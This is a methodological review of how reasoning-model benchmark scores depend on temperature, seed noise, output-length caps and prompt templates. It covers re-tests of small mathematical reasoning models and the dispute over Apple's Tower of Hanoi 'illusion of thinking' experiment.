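Outside testers can no longer run temperature sweeps on several leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In 2024, Renze and Guven tested only models whose temperature they could set, and these included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Two years later, Gerstmayr and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2 out of their temperature sweep and ran both only at the providers' default settings.

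This makes models harder to compare. In the simulation tests, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 91.4% at its default settings, and the best open-weight model scored 82.1% at temperature 0 without reasoning. The gap may be mostly a difference in ability, but nobody outside Anthropic can check by rerunning Claude at temperature 0. Results from open-weight models are a poor guide to how Claude would score at that setting, because Gemma 4 and ministral-3 responded so differently to the same temperatures.

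Being unable to set the temperature matters little to someone who only wants to know how well the product works, since ordinary users cannot set it either. A tester can still send the same question many times and average the results, which measures the randomness at the provider's setting. This does not show whether the score would be the same at another temperature. If the provider changes the setting, the score may also change between two test dates without the tester being able to see why.

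## Re-running small mathematical reasoning models, 2025

Whoever tests an open-weight model controls every setting. In early 2025, research groups were rapidly releasing small open-weight reasoning models and reporting scores on AIME 2024, each using its own settings. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) collected those settings and re-tested the models.

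Most of the models came from one of two families. Qwen2.5 is a family of general models from Alibaba. R1-Distill is a family that DeepSeek made by training small models on reasoning texts from its much larger R1. The groups then trained these models further. Some used supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate worked solutions. Others used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training makes successful responses more likely. Their published AIME 2024 scores rested on settings such as these:

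| Model | Temperature | Output cap (tokens) | Runs averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 0.6 | 32,768 | 64 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 0.6 | 32,768 | 16 |
| s1.1-7B | 0 | 32,768 | 64 |
| LIMR | 0.4 | 3,072 | 4 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | 0 | 3,000 | 1 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo-7B | 1.0 | 16,000 | 32 |

If SimpleRL-Zoo-7B beats Oat-Zero-7B in such a comparison, the reason could be better training, an output-length cap five times as high, a different temperature, or bad luck in Oat-Zero's only run, where each of the 30 answers is worth 3.3 points. The 64 runs of s1.1-7B are also less informative than they seem, because greedy runs differ only through rounding errors.

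To measure these effects separately, Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and AMC 2023 (40 questions from the competition that leads to AIME). They used one software package and one type of processor. They set the temperature to 0.8 and top-p to 0.9, and capped output at 32,768 tokens, except when varying one of those three settings.

### How far apart two seeds can be

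With 20 seeds per model, Hochlehnert and colleagues report standard deviations between seeds of 5 to 15 points. The upper figure can't be right for AIME, which has 30 questions. The result on a question varies most between runs when the model has an even chance of solving it, so if the answers are independent, the standard deviation can be at most √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. The paper's appendix gives 5.2 to 6.3 points for three 1.5B models. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of a newer training method, describes the 15 points as the gap between two seeds. That is more plausible, because with a standard deviation of 6.3 points, about one pair of seeds in eleven would differ by at least 15 points.

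Averaging several runs reduces the noise. For R1-Distill-1.5B, the appendix implies these standard deviations, in percentage points:

| Runs averaged | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| 30 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least 30 seeds for small tests, though they used ten in their own final comparison to save computing time. The noise shrinks steadily with every added run, so 30 is not a threshold, and the number of runs needed depends on the difference a tester wants to detect. The gap between two ten-run averages on AIME has a standard deviation of about 2.7 points, so ten runs can reveal a gain of 8 points but not one of 2.

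### Temperature, top-p and hardware

Average accuracy varied by up to 15 points across temperatures from 0 to 1, and by up to 8 points across top-p values. Higher temperatures generally gave higher peak scores and more variation between seeds.

Some of this variation is seed noise that remains after averaging. If top-p had no effect, each ten-run average on AIME would still be off by about 1.9 points, so the best and worst of ten top-p values would typically be almost 6 points apart. Across nine models, the largest such gap would be 7 or 8 points. The top-p result is therefore about what chance would produce. A 15-point swing is harder to explain by chance, and repetition loops at low temperatures may account for part of it.

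The evidence on hardware has the same weakness. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the models on five computing clusters and found differences of up to 8 points on AIME 2024. When they then used identical software and the same type of processor, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B still averaged 7.3% on their own cluster and 11.3% on a rented one. They note that this gap is larger than the standard deviation, which was just under 4 points, but that figure describes a single run, and the scores are averages of ten. The gap's standard error is about 1.7 points, so the gap is 2.4 standard errors. In a second test, with the software made as deterministic as possible, OpenThinker2-7B scored 53.0% on one type of processor and 57.1% on another, a gap of 1.9 standard errors. Neither result is strong, given how many such comparisons the researchers made.

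There is also little reason to expect one type of processor to give consistently higher scores than another, because differences in rounding act much like a new seed. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) isolated this effect in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* by running R1-Distill-7B greedily on AIME 2024 with 12 combinations of processor type, processor number and batch size. The standard deviation between combinations was 9.15 points in the common 16-bit format BF16 and zero in a more precise 32-bit format. When Hochlehnert and colleagues sampled from the same model, scores differed by 6.3 points between seeds, so a single greedy run in BF16 is no steadier than a single sampled one.

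Hochlehnert and colleagues call the remaining hardware differences of 2 to 5 points irreducible. But if hardware mostly acts as an extra random seed, averaging more runs should reduce them. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, averaged 64 responses per question and found that changing the number of processors a model was split across had a relatively modest effect.

### Caps and chat templates

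Hochlehnert and colleagues varied the cap on output length from 4,096 to 131,072 tokens. Low caps cut responses off and lowered scores, so they advise allowing at least 32,000 tokens. That advice can't apply to models built on Qwen2.5-Math, which work with much shorter texts, and the re-test capped those at 4,096 tokens.

A low cap on output length can also lower every score without changing the order of the models. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), a cap of 3,072 tokens reduced an untrained model's score on AMC questions from 66.0% to 57.3% and its trained version's score from 76.5% to 69.2%. The ranking of the four versions tested stayed the same. All four came from the same starting model, and a comparison between models that write answers of very different lengths would be less reliable.

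Raising the token cap does not fix every long response. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones, even at 10,000 to 15,000 tokens, well below the cap. They associate the excess length itself with failed reasoning. But their charts pool six tests of very different difficulty, and hard questions would produce long responses and wrong answers even if length did no harm.

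The prompt's format also affected scores. A chat template is the set of markers that separates the user's message from the model's reply. The R1-Distill template ends with a marker that opens the model's reasoning, so omitting the template also removes the usual cue to start thinking. Scores fell without a template, especially for models with instruction training. They were highest when the template came with a mathematics prompt that told the model to think step by step and put its final answer in a box. Because the prompt contains both instructions, the experiment doesn't show whether the reasoning instruction or the answer format helped.

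An odder result casts some doubt on both explanations. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored higher on MATH-500 with a paragraph of "Lorem ipsum" placeholder Latin before the question than with the mathematics prompt. In the 2022 comparison, irrelevant phrases had never beaten sensible ones.

### Which models beat their starting point

The final comparison covered more models and six mathematics tests, with ten seeds for AIME and AMC and three for the rest. All models ran on the same hardware and software, but each used the temperature and top-p that had worked best for it. For example, R1-Distill-1.5B ran at temperature 0.9 and top-p 0.7, and Open-RS3 at temperature 0.5 and top-p 0.9.

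These are some of the models that other groups trained from R1-Distill-1.5B by reinforcement learning. The figure after ± is the standard deviation between runs, and † marks a significant gain over the starting model (p < 0.01).

| Model | AIME 2024, as published | AIME 2024, re-tested | AIME 2025, re-tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B (start) | | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 |
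| II-Thought | 34.2 | 32.0 ± 5.9 | 24.0 ± 4.1 |
| STILL-3 | | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 |
| FastCuRL | 43.1 | 36.3 ± 4.6 † | 26.5 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 † |
| Nemotron-RR | | 48.3 ± 6.3 † | 33.0 ± 5.1 † |

Open-RS3's score fell the most on re-testing. Its published score of 46.7%, or 14 of 30 questions, was 17 points above its re-tested average. That gap is more than three times the standard deviation of single-run scores, so one lucky run is unlikely to explain it alone. Picking the best of many saved versions or settings would make such a score more likely.

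DeepScaleR scored higher than FastCuRL on AIME 2024, but only FastCuRL's gain counts as significant. Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged each question's results over the seeds, then tested whether the trained model did better across the 30 questions. Under this test, a gain spread over many questions is more likely to be significant than an equal gain on a few, so DeepScaleR's improvement was presumably concentrated on fewer questions.

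The test checks whether the gain would carry over to similar problems. If only the 30 AIME 2024 questions matter, DeepScaleR's lead of 8.3 points is 3.2 standard errors and STILL-3's lead of 6.0 points is 2.6, so both probably do solve more of those questions than their starting model. On AIME 2025, DeepScaleR keeps a lead of 8 points, while STILL-3 keeps less than 2.

"No significant gain" is weak evidence that a model did not improve, because a moderate improvement can easily fail a test with 30 questions and a 1% significance threshold. Nobody ran an equivalence test to check whether the gains were negligible. For the three Open-RS models, though, the measured gains on AIME 2024 were only 0.2 to 2.6 points.

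### Larger gains on base models

Reinforcement learning improved base models, which have no instruction training, much more. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.3% on MATH-500, and SimpleRL-Zoo, LIMR and Oat-Zero raised this to 76.5–79.4% (p < 0.001 for each). Alibaba's instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%, so ordinary training on mathematics had achieved at least as much.

The AIME results are less clear. LIMR scored 30.7% on the 2024 questions, up from the base model's 20.7%, but only 7.8% on the 2025 questions, where the base model scored 8.7%. Hochlehnert and colleagues suspect overfitting to the 2024 test. They call the 2024 gains significant in the text, but their results table marks none of these three as significant.

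Training can also raise a base model's score without making it better at mathematics, by teaching it to stop after its answer or follow the requested format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, the last of whom also worked on the re-test, examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning and found that most reported starting scores well below those in other evaluations. In one paper, training with random rewards, which carry no information about whether an answer is right, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points. Chandak and colleagues argue that better prompts, answer extraction and sampling settings could produce many such gains without training.

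Chandak and colleagues compare a model's score before training from one evaluation with its score after training from another. Better settings might have raised the trained model's score too, in which case the gain would remain. To find out, both models need to be run in the same test, and Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to publish their trained models so that others can do this.

The re-test's conclusion that supervised fine-tuning works better than reinforcement learning should also be treated with caution. Supervised fine-tuning raised OpenThinker3's score on AIME 2024 from 12.3% to 66.7%, but OpenThinker3 started from an ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen model, whereas R1-Distill had already learned from a larger model's reasoning. When both methods started from R1-Distill-7B, reinforcement learning did better. Skywork-OR1, which used it, gained a significant 8.4 points, while Light-R1,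 which used supervised fine-tuning, gained 0.7.

### Tuned settings or common ones

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning temperature and top-p for each model and then keeping them fixed across tests. If every model runs at the same temperature, such as 0.6, that setting may suit one model and lower another's score. The scores would then partly measure how well the setting fits each model.

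Manik and Wang (2026), in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, show a similar problem with prompts. They tested seven newer open-weight configurations with the same prompts and extraction rules. Phi-4-Reasoning, a Microsoft model, appeared to fail at school mathematics partly because its responses often lacked a final answer that the program could extract. Manik and Wang treat this as a weakness for anyone adding the model to an existing system, but the score understates the model's mathematical ability.

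Tuning settings on the same questions used for the final score can inflate that score. If all 11 temperatures from 0 to 1 were equally good, the best of 11 ten-run averages on AIME would exceed the true accuracy by about 3 points. Searching over top-p as well would add to this. Hochlehnert and colleagues describe no separate questions for tuning and say only that the chosen values worked best empirically. Their final scores seem to come from fresh runs on rented hardware, which would remove the inflation from picking the highest of several noisy averages, but not any gain from settings that happen to suit these particular questions.

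This bias matters less for comparisons if the starting model gets the same treatment as the trained one, as it did in the re-test. It does damage when a paper compares an untuned baseline with a carefully tuned new method, which is close to what Chandak and colleagues found in the papers they examined.

Zhu and colleagues took a middle course and used the developers' recommended settings. Their team includes makers of TinyR1, one of the re-tested models, and they too conclude that favorable test conditions explain part of many claimed gains. At the recommended settings, R1-Distill-1.5B scored 31.2% on AIME 2024 and the 7B version scored 54.4%. Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 28.7% and 52.3% with tuned settings. These results show no sign that tuning improved on the recommended settings, but the differences are small enough to be noise, and Zhu and colleagues used a version of the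 questions that describes the diagrams, which tended to raise scores. Using recommended settings also means that the tester doesn't choose them, though a developer may have picked them by looking at the same benchmark.

The debate doesn't apply to proprietary models that don't let testers set a temperature. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a study of legal questions, ran GPT-5.6 at its default and the other models at 0. *GIM* (2026), a broader benchmark, set no temperature for any model and averaged five runs of each. With open-weight models, a tester can report results under both a common setting and one tuned on older competition problems. If a new method does better under both, its advantage probably doesn't come from the settings.

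### Newer and larger models

Newer models' scores were still noisy. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), even eight-run averages on AIME 2024 varied across seeds, ranging from 42.9% to 47.5% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 67.9% to 71.7% for OLMo-3-7B-Think. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) reports standard deviations of 6 to 8 points between four rounds of testing, and its researchers claim no significance for any single benchmark. *Consensus as Privileged Context* reduced the standard deviation to about 1 point with 32 responses per question.

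Larger models are not much steadier. In the 2025 re-test, 32B models' scores typically varied by 2 to 7 points between seeds on AIME 2024. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) reports high variance for every model over 50 runs of AIME 2025 and warns that two sets of five runs can lead to different conclusions. This variation should shrink once a model solves nearly all 30 questions every time.

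Larger tests make small gains easier to establish. *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2.8-point gain on MATH-500 for Qwen3-1.7B-Base over a comparison method given equal resources. Five seeds were enough for p < 0.001 on these 500 questions, because each method's score varied by only about 0.7 points between seeds.

These repeats all test a finished model. They can't show whether the same training method would produce an equally good model again, because training also involves random choices. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, estimates that supporting a claimed gain of 5 points takes 16 separate training runs per method, and a gain of 2 points takes about 100. The 2025 re-test had only one published model for most methods. Its result for DeepScaleR is good evidence about that model but much weaker evidence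 about the training method used to produce it.

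## Output limits and the Tower of Hanoi dispute

Hochlehnert and colleagues found that low output caps reduced the scores of small reasoning models. In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models fail completely on larger versions of some simple puzzles, and a reply blamed much of the failure on output limits. Testers can partly check the reply's claim by changing only the cap and measuring how many answers it causes to fail.

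### What changes when a model gets more room

Verma gave Qwen3-8B the same 512 GSM8K questions with output caps of 256 and 1,024 tokens. With the higher cap, 197 wrong answers became right and no right answer became wrong. Another 24 answers changed but were scored the same, and the other 291 did not change.

The marks changed in only one direction because Verma used greedy decoding. Both runs should produce nearly the same first 256 tokens, so a response that finishes within them gets the same mark twice. Only the responses that the lower cap cut off can change, and most of those had been wrong. Once nearly every response could finish, raising the cap further had almost no effect. On the full test, 99.47% of the answers were the same at caps of 1,024 and 4,096 tokens, and only one mark changed, from right to wrong.

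Harder problems need far longer outputs. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025, MATH-500, AMC and OlympiadBench. Its average score was 62.4% with a cap of 8,192 tokens and 31.9% with a cap of 2,048. The 2,048-token cap cut off 93.3% of the responses.

A cap this low can also distort comparisons between models. Zeng and colleagues report that an 8-billion-parameter model they had trained to reason briefly beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by 8.3 points at a matched token budget. Both models' responses averaged about 1,500 tokens, but the small model could write up to 8,192 when it needed to. Several of the large models apparently could not. Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, scored 0% on AIME 2025 with an average response of exactly 2,048 tokens, so every response must have hit a cap of that size. Gemini averaged 2,020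 tokens on the same test and scored 10%. These results show how far each model gets in about 2,000 tokens and are weak evidence of which is better at mathematics.

Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, measured the effect on 14 kinds of elementary problem, such as sorting a list or adding up its numbers. They compared Phi-4, an ordinary Microsoft model, with two reasoning versions of it:

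| Model | Output limit | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | Full | 379 | 78.92% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Full | 6,066 | 72.23% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 1,024 tokens | 1,014 | 53.48% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Full | 6,781 | 69.54% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 1,024 tokens | | 44.33% |

Testing Phi-4 and Phi-4-reasoning only with the 1,024-token limit would probably show a gap of about 25 points. The limit accounts for almost 19 of those points, and the other 7 remain without it. Missing answers probably explain little of the remaining gap, because 96% of Phi-4-reasoning's uncapped responses followed the required answer format, compared with 97% of Phi-4's.

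The capped responses averaged 1,014 tokens, so nearly all must have reached the limit or come very close. More than half were still correct, presumably because the model had often written an answer before being cut off and the marking program found it. When there was no marked answer, the program searched for other cues and finally checked the last line.

### How many right answers a cap can hide

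A tester who knows how many responses hit the cap can calculate how much accuracy it might have cost. Let *a* be the measured accuracy and *t* the share of responses that the cap cut off, and suppose that all of those counted as wrong. With enough room, the finished responses would keep their marks. At worst, every cut-off response would still end in a wrong answer, and at best, every one would end in a right answer. The accuracy with enough room, *A*, therefore satisfies

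$$a \le A \le a + t$$

In Verma's GSM8K sweep, Qwen3-8B scored 92.0% with a cap of 512 tokens, and 3.0% of its responses were cut off, so the bounds are 92.0% and 95.0%. With the cap raised to 1,024 tokens, it scored 93.2%, which is within those bounds.

With a cap of 256 tokens, the formula fails. Accuracy was 51.6% and the cap cut off 59.2% of responses, which puts the upper bound at 110.8%. The assumption that cut-off responses were all wrong must be false here. Only 40.8% of responses finished, so at least 10.8% of all responses were cut off and still marked right. If *c* is the share of such responses, the bounds become

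$$a - c \le A \le a - c + t$$

The lower bound is now below the measured score, because a model that continues past a right answer may change it to a wrong one. In the 2,048-token test by Zeng and colleagues, only 6.7% of responses finished, but 31.9% were right. If both figures average the four tests in the same way, at least a quarter of all responses were right even though they were cut off. Because so few responses finished, the bounds include almost every possible score.

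The same cap can give tight bounds on one test and loose ones on another. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran several open-weight models with a cap of 32,768 tokens, about the minimum that Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend. Each model answered every question eight times. The table gives the bounds from the simpler formula for the four reasoning models, with AIME covering 90 problems:

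| Model | MATH-500: cut off | MATH-500: bounds | AIME: cut off | AIME: bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6% | 95.7–96.3% | 9.2% | 72.2–81.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.4% | 95.9–96.3% | 7.9% | 76.3–84.2% |
| Olmo-3-Think-7B | 0.6% | 95.9–96.5% | 11.4% | 70.8–82.2% |
| Olmo-3-Think-32B | 0.3% | 96.2–96.5% | 10.3% | 77.5–87.8% |

On MATH-500, the cap could have lowered each model's score by about half a point at most. On AIME, it could have lowered scores by 8 to 11 points, and all four ranges overlap, so the cap might even have affected the ranking. The AIME responses were about three times as long. Qwen3-8B averaged 16,058 tokens on AIME and 5,251 on MATH-500.

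These AIME bounds are slightly too simple because some cut-off responses contained an answer. Of Qwen3-8B's 720 responses, 66 hit the cap, but the program failed to extract an answer from only 56. At least ten cut-off responses therefore contained an extractable answer, and some of those answers may have been right.

Even a cap four times as high can be too low. *GVS5H*, a 2026 paper on coding, reports that 150 of 500 attempts by Qwen3.8-27B reached a cap of 128,000 tokens. Thirty-five attempts produced no code, and the model scored 66.8%. With a cap of 250,000 tokens, 124 attempts still reached the cap and the score rose to 70.0%, a gain of 16 attempts that could be chance. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Terra and GPT-5.6-Luna, never reached the 128,000-token cap in the same test.

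### Why leaving out cut-off responses does not fix the score

Leaving cut-off responses out of the score means assuming that they would have been right as often as the finished ones, though nobody knows how they would have ended. In the coding test, leaving out the 35 attempts without code raises Qwen3.8-27B's score from 66.8% to 71.8%.

The assumption usually fails because long responses tend to come from hard questions. Suppose a test has 60 short questions and 40 long ones. With enough room, a model would solve 90% of the short questions and 50% of the long ones, for an overall score of 74%. Now suppose the cap cuts off half of the long questions:

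| Treatment of the 20 cut-off responses | Right | Counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 64 | 100 | 64% |
| Leave them out | 64 | 80 | 80% |
| Let them finish | 74 | 100 | 74% |

Counting answers cut off by the output limit as wrong makes the score too low. Leaving them out makes it too high, because the resulting 80% comes from an easier test that is missing half of the long questions.

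Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) faced this choice in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* when they tested GPT-5 on adding binary numbers of increasing length. The cap cut off 3 to 25% of responses, which they counted as wrong. Leaving those responses out would have raised accuracy by up to 0.58 at intermediate lengths, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1.

A gain that large is possible only if the cap cut off at least 58% of the responses at that length. When all cut-off responses count as wrong, leaving them out raises the score by the share cut off times the accuracy of the finished responses, so the gain can't exceed that share. The figures of 3 to 25% must therefore be averages over many lengths. At the worst length, the higher score would be based on fewer than half of the attempts.

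Leaving out the cut-off additions could bias the results, even though all additions at a given length are about equally difficult. A response can run long because the model has made a mistake and is searching for it, so the attempts that finished may be the ones that went smoothly. Counting cut-off additions as failures could also mislead, because the study compared theories about which tasks are hard for this type of model. A theory could look right when the model had only reached its output limit.

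The accuracy gained by leaving out cut-off responses equals their share of all responses multiplied by the difference in accuracy between finished and cut-off responses. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) reports both numbers for each model and task. On one task, the cap cut off 48.5% of Phi-4-reasoning-plus's responses. Their pass rate was 45 points lower than that of the finished ones, so leaving them out would raise the model's pass rate by 22 points. On the same task, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct's few cut-off responses had a pass rate 23 points higher than its finished ones, so leaving them out would slightly lower the model's pass rate.

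Excluding cut-off questions does less harm when the cap affects both conditions being compared equally. *CleanScore* (2026) compares models' scores on public test questions with their scores on fresh rewrites, to test whether prior exposure to the originals raises scores. The cap cut off 24.5% of OLMo-2-7B's responses to public questions and 25.8% of its responses to rewrites. Excluding the affected questions changed its advantage on the public versions from 1.5 points to −0.8. For two other models, the estimate moved by only 0.2 points. The estimates after exclusion apply only to questions that the models could answer within the cap.

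### Imposed caps and reasoning that ends by itself

An output cap sets the same limit for every question, whereas a model that ends its own reasoning can stop early on easy questions and continue on hard ones. The scores can be very different even when the average length is the same.

With a cap of 2,048 tokens, Qwen3-4B scored 31.9%. Zeng and colleagues also trained two versions of the model to reason briefly. Under an 8,192-token cap, these versions averaged 1,886 and 2,026 tokens per response and scored 61.0% and 62.3%, almost the same as the original model with that cap. On AIME, their averages rose to 2,253 and 2,532 tokens, so they still used more tokens on hard problems than the lower cap would have allowed.

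*Settle* (2026) compares the two approaches at almost equal token use. With a cap of 2,560 tokens, Qwen3-4B used 2,314 tokens on average and scored 80.8%. A version trained to stop once its answer had settled used 2,356 tokens and scored 93.7%. In both cases, the testers forced an answer from any unfinished response, much as Kojima and colleagues did with a second call in 2022.

Forcing a model to answer when it runs out of tokens can change whether a training method appears to help. With a cap of about 16,000 tokens, training the model to stop earlier raised its score without forced answers from 93.89% to 94.38%. When the testers forced answers from unfinished responses, the same training lowered the score from 95.23% to 94.73%. The trained model was slightly less accurate, but it scored higher without forced answers because it finished more of its responses within the cap.

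The cap that a model had during training also affects how it does at test time. *Budget Internalization* (2026) gives the accuracy of two versions of a model, one trained with a cap of about 4,000 tokens and the other with about 8,000:

| Cap during the test | Trained with 4k cap | Trained with 8k cap |
|---|---|---|
| 2k | 17.22% | 1.30% |
| 4k | 35.93% | 24.26% |
| 8k | 44.26% | 50.19% |
| 16k | 47.59% | 53.70% |
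| 64k | 48.15% | 53.70% |

When output is capped at 4,000 tokens, the version trained with a lower token limit leads by almost 12 points, but at 8,000 it trails by 6. A tester who used only one cap could report either version as the better model, depending on the cap.

A prompt that asks for more written work can lower scores for the same reason. In *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026), small models had to choose the most profitable bid in an auction. With a cap of 768 tokens, reasoning let Qwen3-8B recover 66% of the value it would otherwise have lost. Adding an instruction to end by listing each option's expected profit reduced this to 44%. Of the 107 new errors, 61 came from lists that the cap cut off. With 4,096 tokens and no such instruction, four models, including Qwen3-8B, recovered 99–100%, with median response lengths of 980 to 1,390 tokens.

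A model can score lower with unfinished reasoning than with none. *Broken Chains* (2026) reports that a Gemini model solved 67% of AIME problems without a chain of thought and 17% when testers cut its chain of thought short. The paper suggests that incomplete reasoning can mislead a model. A simpler explanation is that many of the shortened responses never reached an answer, whereas a model that answers directly always gives one. Making the model answer after the cut would help distinguish these explanations. The effect also varied greatly between models. With 10% of their usual tokens, the OpenAI and DeepSeek models scored 0%, while Grok scored 83%.

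### Does longer reasoning help?

Models usually do much better on hard mathematics when they can reason at length. Althoubi ran Qwen3-8B on AIME with reasoning mode off and on, changing nothing else. Accuracy rose from 19.4% to 72.2%, and the average response grew from 5,005 to 16,058 tokens. The gain for Qwen3-32B was slightly larger, from 22.5% to 76.3%.

However, among responses from the same model in the same mode, longer ones are more often wrong. In Althoubi's results on MATH-500, a randomly chosen correct response was shorter than a randomly chosen wrong one from the same model 84 to 93% of the time, depending on the model.

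Question difficulty could explain both results, as well as the long wrong answers that Hochlehnert and colleagues found. A model might write 2,000 tokens on an easy problem and solve it 95% of the time, then write 10,000 on a hard one and solve it 40% of the time. The longer response would look worse even if the extra tokens had raised the model's chance on the hard problem from 10% to 40%. Althoubi's results fit this account, because length predicted errors just as well in non-reasoning models. The link was strongest in Gemma-3-27B, which had no reasoning training.

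Difficulty may not be the whole explanation. Srivastava and colleagues examined about 5,000 responses by hand and found models that repeatedly checked correct work or contradicted themselves. On one division problem, Phi-4 and Phi-4-reasoning both gave the right answer, but Phi-4 used 47 tokens and Phi-4-reasoning used 1,456. On another problem, the reasoning model went wrong while checking an average and gave an incorrect answer.

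These examples show waste and some harm, but they do not show that shorter reasoning would have been more accurate overall. Phi-4 and Phi-4-reasoning differ in training as well as response length. When Srivastava and colleagues asked Phi-4-reasoning to be concise, it used 63% fewer tokens and became less accurate, so some of the extra text was useful for that model at least.

Changing the reasoning effort of a single model is a better test. On the same elementary problems, GPT-5 scored 97% at both medium and high effort. OpenAI's o3 scored 97% at low, medium and high effort, using about 8% more tokens at the higher settings. The extra reasoning brought little benefit, but the models had only three points left to gain. These results don't conflict with the large gains on AIME, where the models had much more room to improve.

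The best length also seems to depend on the question. In *DiffAdapt*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3-4B with three strategies, each with its own prompt, temperature and length cap (40%, 50% or 100% of the maximum). They then calculated the score of an ideal selector that always picks a strategy that leads to the right answer, whenever one does. On average over eight tests, this selector beat the best single strategy by 7.2%.

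Part of that gain comes from having three attempts. If each strategy had an independent 50% chance on a question, the ideal selector would succeed 87.5% of the time, even if length made no difference. A fairer comparison would give the best single strategy three attempts. The experiment also can't separate the effect of length from the effects of prompt and temperature.

### Apple's puzzle experiment

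*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) controlled difficulty directly by using four puzzles that could be enlarged step by step without changing the rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

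The number of moves grows quickly. To move *n* disks, the player first moves the upper *n* − 1 out of the way, then moves the largest disk, then puts the others back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so that *n* disks need at least

$$2^n - 1$$

moves. Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255, and fifteen take 32,767.

Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on and off, and compared DeepSeek-R1 to V3, a related model without reasoning training. They also tested o3-mini and a smaller R1 model. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move. A solution did not have to be the shortest possible, but one illegal move made it wrong.

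On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, the reasoning models scored higher. Beyond a certain size, which depended on the puzzle and the model, both kinds scored zero. Shojaee and colleagues call this a "complete accuracy collapse". It happened at around seven or eight disks on the Tower of Hanoi.

As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models wrote longer reasoning until they approached the collapse, then wrote less, although they were well below the token limit. Shojaee and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' reasoning effort does not scale properly with difficulty. They also report that giving the models an explicit solution algorithm did not help.

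### The reply

Within days, Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the results mostly reflect the experiment's design. Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, wrote most of the reply, which makes three main points.

One is about space. Lawsen measured about 10 tokens per move with OpenAI's tokenizer, which gives these lengths for a full list of moves:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Share of 64,000 |
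|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 2% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

No model could list the solution for 13 disks in 64,000 tokens. Lawsen adds that models sometimes abbreviate on purpose. In another user's replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued but that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". A program that checks for a complete list marks such an answer as a failure, whether or not the model could have continued.

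In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The boat held three people in puzzles with more than three pairs. With six or more pairs, that puzzle has no solution, so a model that correctly said so would still have scored zero.

Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, although the full list of moves would take more than 300,000. Lawsen concludes that the models understand the solution and that the original test mostly measured their ability to write out every move.

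### What the output limit can explain

The output limit fully explains the failures at 13 disks or more, because a complete list of moves does not fit within it. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed their results for more than 12 disks.

The output limit cannot explain the collapse at seven or eight disks. The list of moves for eight disks takes 2,550 tokens, so a model could write it out 25 times within the limit. An earlier version of the reply assumed that models repeat the whole list after every move. Under that assumption, the total length grows with the square of the number of moves, and models would reach the limit at six or seven disks, close to the actual collapse. Readers pointed out that models don't write their solutions this way. The revised reply drops the assumption and concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit.

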